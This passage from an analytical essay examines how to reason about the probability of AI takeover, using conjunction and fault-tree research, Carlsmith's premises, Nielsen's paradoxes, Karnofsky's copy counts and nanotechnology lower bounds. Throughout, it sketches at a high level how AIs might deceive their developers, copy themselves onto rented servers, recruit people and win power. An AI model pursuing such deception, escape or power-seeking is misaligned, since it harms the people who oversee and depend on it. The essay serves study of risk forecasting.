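A forecaster who explains how an AI would get weapons manufactured gives critics something to check. The added detail also makes the scenario less probable, because the AI might get weapons some other way or win without any. An AI victory could still be likely even if every path to it is unlikely, depending on how many paths there are and whether they could all fail for the same reason.

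### Multiplying along one path

The conjunction rule is that several things happening together can never be more probable than any one of them:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

It holds because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens. How far the probability drops depends on how closely the two are connected:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely if the ones before it have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, even though none of the steps looks far-fetched. For the whole scenario to be as likely as not, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

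That 11 per cent is the probability of one exact path. If an AI could reach the same outcome without step four, the outcome is more probable than the path, but the calculation doesn't show how much more.

People often break the conjunction rule without noticing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When they were told only that she was a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule. People made the mistake because feminism fitted the description so well. The mistake is also easy to reproduce. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital models of its respondents,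 surveyed more than 2,000 people. On a scale from 1 to 6, one group gave "bank teller" an average of 2.43, and another gave "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" 3.38.

In a story about the future, the added detail is usually a cause, and causes can mislead people too. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the man over 55 was a different man, Mr G., and the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Mr F.'s age helps explain his heart attack, but Mr G.'s age does not.

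Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts at companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.) Two similar pairs of questions produced smaller effects.

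| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. A diplomatic break would have been quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and that higher probability raises people's estimate of both happening. They give the example of a lawyer who guesses at an unproven motive, which makes the case more coherent and perhaps more persuasive but can only make it less probable.

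In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the Poland result to warn about futurists, asking how many details people's favourite futurists tack onto their predictions. He also pointed out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read "a break" as "a break without an invasion".

But the separate groups also make it hard to tell which estimate was wrong. Forecasters asked only about a diplomatic break might not have thought of an invasion of Poland, while those who read about one might have realised that it was the most likely cause of a break. In that case, 0.14 per cent was too low, and the added detail corrected an oversight. (Neither event happened in 1983, but that is weak evidence about probabilities this small.) Similarly, a reader who becomes more worried about AI after reading a detailed takeover story may have been misled by the detail, or may have learned of a path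 they had missed.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people make far fewer such errors when asked about frequencies. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins has some sympathy for this programme but much less for the attempt to discredit the original findings. Asking for percentages is not enough to prevent the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. In any case, a superintelligence has never taken over, so there is no direct frequency to ask about.

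### Paths that nobody listed

People also make the opposite mistake and neglect possibilities that nobody has mentioned. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that has a branch for each kind of failure. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, and a last branch for "all other problems".

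The experimenters asked students to imagine 100 delays caused by cars that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many came from each branch of a tree of possible causes. One group of 93 saw the whole tree, while groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three branches missing. Anyone who noticed that the battery branch was missing should have counted battery failures under "all other problems". Judging by the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), few seem to have done so. The experimenters then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

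| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (starting system, ignition, mischief) | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students (battery, fuel system, other engine problems) | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics (starting system, ignition, mischief) | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "other", while students with the same branches missing moved about 16 per cent. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't correct fully for what was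 missing.

In another experiment, people who saw a cut tree also gave a lower probability for starting failures from all causes than people who saw the full tree. So leaving out paths can lower someone's estimate of the outcome's probability. A critic may be making this mistake if they conclude that takeover is improbable because hacking, bribery and engineered viruses each seem improbable.

There may be a sensible reason for the effect. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, including credibility. If a diagram looks like an expert's work, it is reasonable to assume that it covers most of what can go wrong with a car. The same assumption isn't reasonable for a list of ways an AI might win, because nobody knows enough to write a nearly complete one.

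Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation for results like these. They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares A with its only alternative, B,

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

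Breaking a description into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" tends to seem more probable than "death from an accident", though they are the same event. If A and B each have a support of 1, the judged probability of A is 50 per cent. If someone unpacks B and its support rises to 2, the judged probability of A drops to 33 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about A.

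Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors do this as well. They gave 59 doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. The other half had a longer list that named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, which the short list had left under "none of the above". They gave those three diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. They gave gastroenteritis 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent from the doctors with the short list.

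Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four prognoses, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The averages were 14, 26, 55 and 69 per cent. Exactly one of the four had to come true, so the figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but they came to 164. With only two options, the problem disappeared. Medical students who judged whether the patient would survive his stay in hospital gave an average of 78 per cent, and those who judged whether he would die gave 21 per cent. (This tidy result isn't universal. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found pairs of judgements that added up to more than 100 per cent, and others that added up to less.)

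Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. People estimating the chance of an AI takeover could do the same. Someone who lists bribery, hacking and engineered viruses as ways for the AI to win should also list ways for it to lose, such as an employee who notices missing money, a rival AI that reports the plot or a virus that turns out to be harmless. If one side gets a detailed list and the other only a vague summary, such as "humanity stops it somehow", the comparison will favour the side with the list.

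### Adding up the paths

The probability of an outcome is the sum over every distinct path to it, including the ones nobody has thought of:

P(outcome) = P(path 1) + P(path 2) + … + P(all unlisted paths)

"Distinct" means that no two of the paths can both happen. If they can, the sum counts some cases twice.

Suppose an AI has thirty possible ways to take over, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working. The chance that all thirty fail is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 26 per cent. The outcome is certainly worth worrying about, even though no single path is worth much worry. Proving that one of the thirty is impossible lowers the chance of a takeover only from 26.0 to 25.3 per cent.

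Now suppose that all thirty paths need the same condition, which has a 20 per cent chance of being true. The chance that at least one path works can't be more than 20 per cent however many paths there are, because none of them works unless the condition holds. If each path still has a 1 per cent chance overall, it must have a 5 per cent chance when the condition holds. If the paths are otherwise independent, at least one of them then works in 79 per cent of those cases, so the total chance is 79 per cent of 20 per cent, or about 16 per cent. With a hundred paths, the total would be 63 per cent without the shared condition and just under 20 per cent with it.

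The paths in takeover scenarios share three conditions. Someone has to build a superintelligence, its aims have to conflict with ours, and people have to fail to stop it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares assume the first, since their claim is about what happens *if* anyone builds it, but they have to argue for the other two. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence would be hostile should not put the chance that it would take over above 20 per cent, even after reading a hundred stories about how a hostile one could win.

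Critics can use the same arithmetic. Showing that Sable's plague wouldn't spread removes only one path, and probably not a very likely one. The total probability would fall much more if critics showed that every path needs years of slow laboratory work that people would notice. The Understanding AI reviewer's doubts about experiments therefore matter more than complaints about a particular weapon.

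Long lists of paths are also risky because small overestimates add up, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the EA Forum, points out. If the thirty paths really have a 0.2 per cent chance each and a forecaster rates each at 1 per cent, the forecaster will get a total of 26 per cent instead of about 6. The post adds that people seldom write out such a sum. Instead they call a case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many possibilities would be enough, and the overestimate stays hidden. The physicians in Tel Aviv overshot by 64 percentage points with only four possibilities, all of them familiar.

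### Would most paths end in the same place?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the outcome is easier to predict than the path because they think different paths lead to the same outcome. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the book's online resources, they explain that the end is an easy call "when almost all pathways have the same endpoint". They think ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing than one, and they sketch some other openings. In one, AI progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In another, progress never speeds up suddenly, and AIs gradually take over more of the economy while people patch each problem as it comes up, until on an ordinary day the AIs have become able to cut humanity out.

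A hundred such stories by the same two people would mostly show that they expect the same ending each time. The number of stories also depends on how finely someone divides them. An AI that robs a bank in London and an AI that robs a bank in Paris could count as one path or two. This sort of division can mislead people. *Fault Trees* also found that splitting a branch into two made it seem more important. "Almost all pathways" therefore has to mean pathways with almost all of the probability, and a list of stories doesn't show how probable each pathway is.

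Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone who isn't persuaded to write an equally detailed story of their own. They say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that, in their experience, optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. This is a good exercise because it forces optimists to spell out their side too. But the judgement that these stories are unrealistic comes from chapters 4 and 6 of the book, so someone who rejects those chapters will think the stories are fine.

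Better evidence of convergence would come from changing the starting point and seeing whether the outcome changes. Researchers have no superintelligences to compare, but they could train many AIs by different methods and check whether they develop the same unwanted aims. If they did, that would support one of the conditions that all the takeover paths share. If a fairly small change in training removed those aims, the paths would not all lead to the same outcome.

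A test of the fight itself would be harder. One team could plan for the AI and another for the defenders, with a referee both trusted. They could play many times from different starting conditions, such as an AI with no access to laboratories or defenders with a loyal AI. If the AI's team won from nearly every starting point, that would be fairly strong evidence of convergence, because a superintelligence should do at least as well as the human players. If the defenders won, forecasters could fairly answer that the AI's team wasn't a superintelligence, so a loss would be weaker evidence than a win. The games would still show which starting conditions make the most difference.

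Tversky and Kahneman also noted that people who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome that comes from a series of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan that fails. Developers therefore probably underestimate how many ways their plan for keeping an AI under control could go wrong. Readers of a takeover story may make the same mistake about the AI's plan. But an AI that can try something else when a step fails doesn't need every step to work, whereas people who have lost control of a superintelligence may not get a second attempt. Early on, however, while the AI is weak and has to hide, being caught once might end its attempt.

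### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk by multiplying along a chain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AIs that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them.
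2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build AIs that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed AIs will seek power in ways that do a lot of harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
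6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates to get about 5 per cent. Their geometric mean is about 61 per cent, so he could reach that result without considering any one premise far-fetched.

Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, according to a copy of the entry, but prediction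 markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

Using 50 per cent for every stage ignores what a candidate's earlier results show about his strength. Suppose a quarter of candidates like Trump are strong and have a 95 per cent chance of passing each stage, while the rest are weak and have a 35 per cent chance. Before the race, the chance of passing the first stage is 50 per cent, as Silver thought. But the chance of passing all six is about 18.5 per cent rather than 2 per cent, because a candidate who survives the early stages is probably a strong one. After four stages, the chance of passing the other two is 86 per cent.

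Yudkowsky also objects that people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100 per cent, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He adds that the outcome may not require every stage, and concludes that multiplying the stages' probabilities is "a doomed methodology".

Silver's case is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because things with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. The Arbital entry accepts that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable. People also make the opposite error with chains. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the finding that people fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events, and suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain it. In everyday life, success at one stage is often good evidence of success at the next, so people may assume the same of chains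 where it isn't.

Carlsmith avoided the most basic version of the mistake, since he made every premise conditional on the ones before it. He also included an appendix about the problems with multi-step arguments, which contains a version with only three premises. That version comes to about 5 per cent as well, with an average of about 37 per cent per premise. If the number of stages had been driving the answer, the shorter version should have given a higher one. (A sceptic could reply that Carlsmith already had 5 per cent in mind and chose figures to match.)

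In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent to the premises of the three-premise version, which multiply to about 77 per cent. He thought even this was a bit low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without satisfying all three premises. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous AI by accident, without finding it attractive to deploy.

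The stronger objection to Carlsmith's estimate is that his premises describe one broad family of paths, and the risk from everything else belongs in the "other" branch. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader quotes him as saying that he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises. The reader thought this still left him far too confident that there wouldn't be a disaster. The fault-tree experiments are a reason to suspect that a point or two is too little, though they can't show how much to add. Carlsmith told Soares that "things we can't think of right now" might be the biggest source of danger by far.

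*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which disaster requires six conditions to hold, with Soares's, in which any one of several would be enough. Both can validly describe the same world. Someone could also list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each a 61 per cent chance and conclude that survival has a probability of 5 per cent. The choice of model depends on what would happen if people did nothing special, which multiplying probabilities can't settle. Disaster needs a chain of failures if a superintelligence would be safe by default, but if it would be dangerous by default, survival needs a chain of successes.

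Multiplying conditional probabilities is still correct, and it lets readers see which premise they disagree with, unlike a general statement that most paths lead to ruin. Soares used Carlsmith's list this way, and their exchange quickly turned to specific questions, such as whether an AI could design dangerous nanotechnology mostly by thinking. If Yudkowsky is right that people avoid extreme probabilities, the remedy is to give extreme ones where the evidence supports them, as Soares did.

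In May 2022, about a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He had called the original figure "highly-unstable", and one reason is that raising the average premise's probability from 61 to 68 per cent is enough to double the total. Soares had wanted a higher figure, but the revision doesn't show that Carlsmith had committed a fallacy, since he could have changed his mind about any of the premises. The total also rises when an early premise comes true. If someone gave the incentives premise 80 per cent and now considers it certain, their estimate goes up by a quarter even if their other probabilities stay the same.

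Even the revised figure can't be compared directly with MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent. Carlsmith was estimating the chance that people build such AIs and lose control of them by 2070, and Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if the technology came after 2070. The book's claim assumes that someone has already built a superintelligence. A person who saw a 50 per cent chance that someone would build one by 2070, and a 10 per cent chance that someone would build one and it would cause a catastrophe by then, would be giving a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe once it existed. That is still far below 90 per cent, and most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether people could control the AI, or stop it if they couldn't.

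## How much of the path can be specified

A forecaster who thinks people couldn't stop a superintelligence has to decide how much of its plan to describe. A locksmith warning a bank has a similar choice. The locksmith can say only that thieves will get into the vault, or can add that they might bribe a guard, copy a key or disable the alarm. The locksmith could also describe the thieves doing all three over one weekend, or go further and give the guard's name and the lock's combination.

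Warnings about AI can stop at the same four levels of detail: the outcome, the resources and channels an AI could use, one worked example of a path, or instructions that someone could follow.

Turing wrote that machines would take control but didn't say how. A claim that gives only an outcome is the most probable kind, because any path to that outcome would make it true. But its credibility depends entirely on general premises, such as a large gap in skill, and someone who doubts those premises has nothing else to examine.

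A scenario gains a good deal by naming resources and channels. Some people doubt that software could do anything outside a computer, and such a list can remind them that people already make money, hire staff and break into computer systems over the internet. It gives criminals almost nothing new. But it doesn't show that an AI could combine these methods against people trying to stop it, and readers may assume the list is complete.

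Spelling out a path lets specialists check each step. A security engineer can judge whether the AI could steal its own weights, and a virologist can judge whether the pandemic is plausible. If they find no impossible step, a critic who thought that no path existed has to reconsider. But each added detail makes the scenario less probable, and critics may reject the conclusion because the proposed mechanism is wrong, as many geologists did with Wegener's theory of continental drift.

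Instructions would come closest to proof, because people could try them, but they would also give every reader the means to do the damage. They would be odd evidence about superintelligence too, since they would show that a human could do it. Much of the extra credibility could come from a private check, in which someone confirms that the method works without publishing it.

### Nielsen's three paradoxes

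The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk from superintelligence seriously but thinks the subject itself makes a strong argument hard to write. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he explains why with three "persuasion paradoxes".

The first is that a fully convincing path would itself be dangerous. Nielsen's example is a cheap antimatter bomb. Working instructions for one would persuade far more people than saying that a superintelligence might invent one, but they would also let people build it. An AI investor complained to him that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathises, but thinks this vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve".

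He is right about instructions. It is less clear that the paradox justifies stopping much earlier, and two cases in his later essay, *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), point in different directions. Mirror bacteria would be copies of ordinary bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life explained the danger in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They specified the organism and why defences would fail, and the case was convincing enough to change the plans of people whose own research was at stake.

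The other case involves Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. After McPhee published the remark, at least two people came up with plausible designs. Nobody is known to have built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get. So even a hint can reveal too much when lack of knowledge is what stops people, but a story about an AI that earns money and hires people reveals very little.

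A forecaster who says that the convincing version of a scenario is too dangerous to publish is also asking readers to take the claim on trust. A sceptic could just as easily claim to know of a secret defence. Either could show their evidence to experts in confidence, and if they refuse, their claim should count for little.

The second paradox is that a convincing warning may prevent what it predicts. If someone around 1940 had proved that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, Nielsen suggests, people would have been much less likely to build and use them. This makes forecasts harder to score afterwards, but no harder to argue for. A forecaster can say what will happen if nobody acts, as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does. Biologists can check the reasoning behind the warning about mirror bacteria even if nobody ever makes them. If anything, this paradox is a reason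 to give more detail, because a warning has to convince people before it can prevent anything.

The third is that, by definition, a path people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Nielsen connects this with Vinge's "opaque wall across the future", but adds that the wall isn't completely opaque. A superintelligence couldn't break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and it probably couldn't solve some computing problems.

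As stated, this paradox conflates thinking of a plan with carrying it out. Anyone can describe an AI that holds a million private conversations at once and remembers every word, but no person could do it. A plan can also be very hard to find but easy to check, like many mathematical proofs. The paradox does imply that people's scenarios will leave out the paths that only a superintelligence would think of.

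Nielsen says that all three obstacles would exist even if worries about AI were "total baloney", and that they hinder arguments on both sides. For most dangers, such as meteor strikes, the lack of a detailed scenario would be a reasonable argument against worrying. That argument isn't very compelling for AI, because people have good reasons not to write such a scenario. This weakens one argument for scepticism but doesn't strengthen the case for alarm, and Nielsen doesn't claim that it does. He thinks that the existing arguments for and against the danger "aren't very good", and he considers "probability of doom" a misleading concept because the outcome depends on what people choose to do.

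Nielsen's 2025 essay shows how much a writer can say without giving instructions. It begins with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for a deadly virus, then considers sceptical replies: the AI would refuse, the virus may be biologically impossible, the cultist could have found it all with a search engine, and hardly anyone wants to end the world. Nielsen says that the scenario isn't meant to convince anyone and is only a way to examine the arguments. The sceptical reply he rates highest is that institutions would stop the plot by screening orders for genetic material, sending in the police and using AIs of their own. That reply doesn't dispute any step of the cultist's plan. More detail about the virus wouldn't answer it, because it is about the defenders, whom most scenarios describe much less fully.

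Nielsen thinks much of the remaining disagreement comes from people needing different amounts of evidence to be convinced. He compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models only began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s. Arguments about superintelligence are still at the toy-model stage, and he doubts they can become as reliable as climate models, because a superintelligence might do something decisive that nobody could have predicted.

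### Paths open to a weaker agent

A forecaster can partly get round the opaque wall by describing a path that doesn't need superintelligence. A lower-bound path is a path open to a weaker agent, offered to show that a stronger agent has at least that option. The argument goes:

1. An agent with capability K could win by this path.
2. A superintelligence would have at least capability K.
3. So a superintelligence could win by this path, even if it would probably choose a better one.

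If an ordinary cyclist can reach the next town in an hour, so can a professional, and we can see this without knowing anything about professional racing. Nielsen's third paradox becomes an advantage here, because people can check a path that they can describe.

The argument also works with probabilities. If the weaker agent has a 30 per cent chance of winning by the path, the superintelligence has at least a 30 per cent chance, provided that it doesn't pick a worse path by mistake. That is frightening but far below MIRI's 90 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent requires either a path that nearly always works or a separate argument about how much better the superintelligence would do.

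K also has to include resources. A professional cyclist without a bicycle won't reach the next town in an hour.

### Karnofsky's count

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the best-known argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He briefly describes the usual case, in which a superintelligence invents overwhelming technology, then sets it aside. He assumes instead that the AIs are about as capable as people and asks how many there would be.

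Developers need far more computing power to train an AI than to run one copy of it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will therefore already own enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second:

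10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work. If the developers use as much computing power to run the AI as they used to train it, they can run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. It is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion.

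The figures assume that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could. They also assume a running cost one tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Changing only the running cost to her central estimate would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky says that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would give more than 300 million, because they also make training more expensive.

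Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) later made a similar count, starting from a real company's hardware. It estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a day, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get an estimate of 7 million, and stressed that this applied only to tasks that AI could already do.

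The forum post *Counting AGIs* quotes a prediction by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a figure for superintelligent AIs.

| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Human-level AIs on the hardware that trained the first one | About 300 million |
| Aschenbrenner, in *Counting AGIs* | AIs equivalent to a human, once human-level AI exists | Perhaps 100 million |
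| Epoch AI | Digital workers OpenAI could run in 2025, on tasks AI could do | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) |
| AI 2027 | Superintelligent copies thinking 50 times as fast as people, on 6% of one company's computing power | About 1 million |

The estimated number of workers depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, roughly as Karnofsky did, and got only about 100,000 workers. At the speed Epoch AI estimated for the hardware running OpenAI's models in 2025, 10^30 FLOP would take about 270 years. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would therefore require a huge expansion in computing power, which companies are spending heavily to build.

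The figure of 300 million AIs is the most solid part of the argument, and even a tenth of that would be a very large workforce. But working-age adults would still outnumber 300 million AIs by about 16 to one. Karnofsky expects the AIs to close this gap by earning money, renting more hardware and finding ways to run more copies on it, until there are billions. They would also need somewhere to operate where people couldn't switch them off, which they might get by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that run them. Karnofsky presents these only as examples and doesn't set out a step-by-step path.

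His argument depends mostly on a premise that he asks readers to grant at the start, that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He uses it to answer the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs that balance one another. If the AIs all cooperate, he says, the outcome depends on their total strength relative to that of people. This is true, but the objection is mainly that they might not all cooperate. Copies of one model could easily share the same aims, but it is harder to see why models built by rival companies would.

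A conspiracy of that size would also be hard to hide. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving the plan away, people would get about 300 warnings a year. Karnofsky expects such warnings, but he thinks people would catch individual AIs stealing or lying and keep using AI anyway, because the great majority would behave well while they waited for an opportunity.

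The second premise of the lower-bound argument also needs care here, because Karnofsky's AIs are dangerous by being so numerous. A superintelligence that ran as a few copies in one closely watched building would beat each of his AIs at any task, but it wouldn't have their numbers. He considers a world with few AIs, and suggests that one of them could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit some people and quietly rent more computers. In that version the AI depends on its skill at escaping, so the calculation about copies adds little to the argument.

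### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky's usual example needs much more advanced technology. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, he uses nanotechnology as his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI could kill everyone. In this scenario, the AI gets people to make its first molecular machines without realising what the machines are for, and those machines build better ones.

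The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed machines built by putting molecules exactly where the designer wants them. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the desktop-sized "nanofactories" Drexler imagined, which would assemble objects from data files, as a 3D printer does. Nobody has ever been able to build one.

Exploratory engineering means working out from known science what future machines could do. Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard recommended it for AI safety in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), because testing and formal proof apply only to systems that already exist. Exploratory engineers get reliable answers by choosing cautious assumptions. Drexler, for instance, studied computers made of sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse than electronic ones, though nobody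 thought they would be the best.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an older example. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of dust, allowing 100 atoms for each bit of information. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. Biology similarly sets a lower bound on what tiny machines can do. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good designer should be able to improve on them, since evolution can only make small changes to what already exists.

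These are lower bounds on what physics allows. The argument about weaker agents needs a lower bound on what some agent can do, and for nanotechnology nobody knows K. Karnofsky's path is meant to be open to an agent of known ability, but this one isn't, because human engineers haven't managed it. Feynman's calculation was correct, but more than sixty years later ordinary memory cards still don't store information that densely. Nielsen separates what physics allows from what an agent can discover by imagining an all-knowing oracle. People could ask it whether there is any cheap and simple way to destroy the world, which is a question about physics. A superintelligence might not discover such a way even if one exists, because it could be vastly cleverer than us and still know far less than the oracle. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat these as separate questions, and say it is only their best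 guess that a superintelligence could work out how to build nanotechnology.

titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations as a computational physicist, looked into how far the research had got in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. A group called the Nanofactory Collaboration had set out in the early 2000s to build one of Drexler's factories, and hoped to have commercial versions by 2030. They first needed a tool that could place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. In one set of simulations, the best version of the tool pulled the atoms off again four times out of five. (A later paper reported that it worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe.)

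Only one experimental team joined the project. It gave up on diamond after ten months because diamond surfaces are extremely hard to image, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an attempt had worked. They moved to silicon and made a mechanical switch from a few atoms. titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all, and adds that a technology isn't inevitable just because it is "not proven to be impossible".

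This is good evidence about human research, but a reader complained that it was weak evidence about a superintelligence. titotal answered that an AI would still have to wait for people to deliver parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and that accurate simulations can take weeks even on supercomputers. Another reader pointed out that a patient AI could wait for weeks or even months.

How much experimental work an AI could skip depends on what people have already measured. Nielsen expects a superintelligence to make discoveries by thought alone where accurate theories already exist, but to need observations where the answer depends on historical accidents, as it does in most of biology. Protein folding is a useful test because Yudkowsky's older versions of the nanotechology story had a superintelligence solve it as an early step. AI has since become very good at predicting protein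 shapes. But Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2026) points out that it learned from decades of laborious experiments, and that it may need a lot more data to predict how proteins move and interact with drugs. Yudkowsky was right that machines could solve the problem, but their success doesn't show that they could have done it without the experimental data.

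### When a blocked path is evidence

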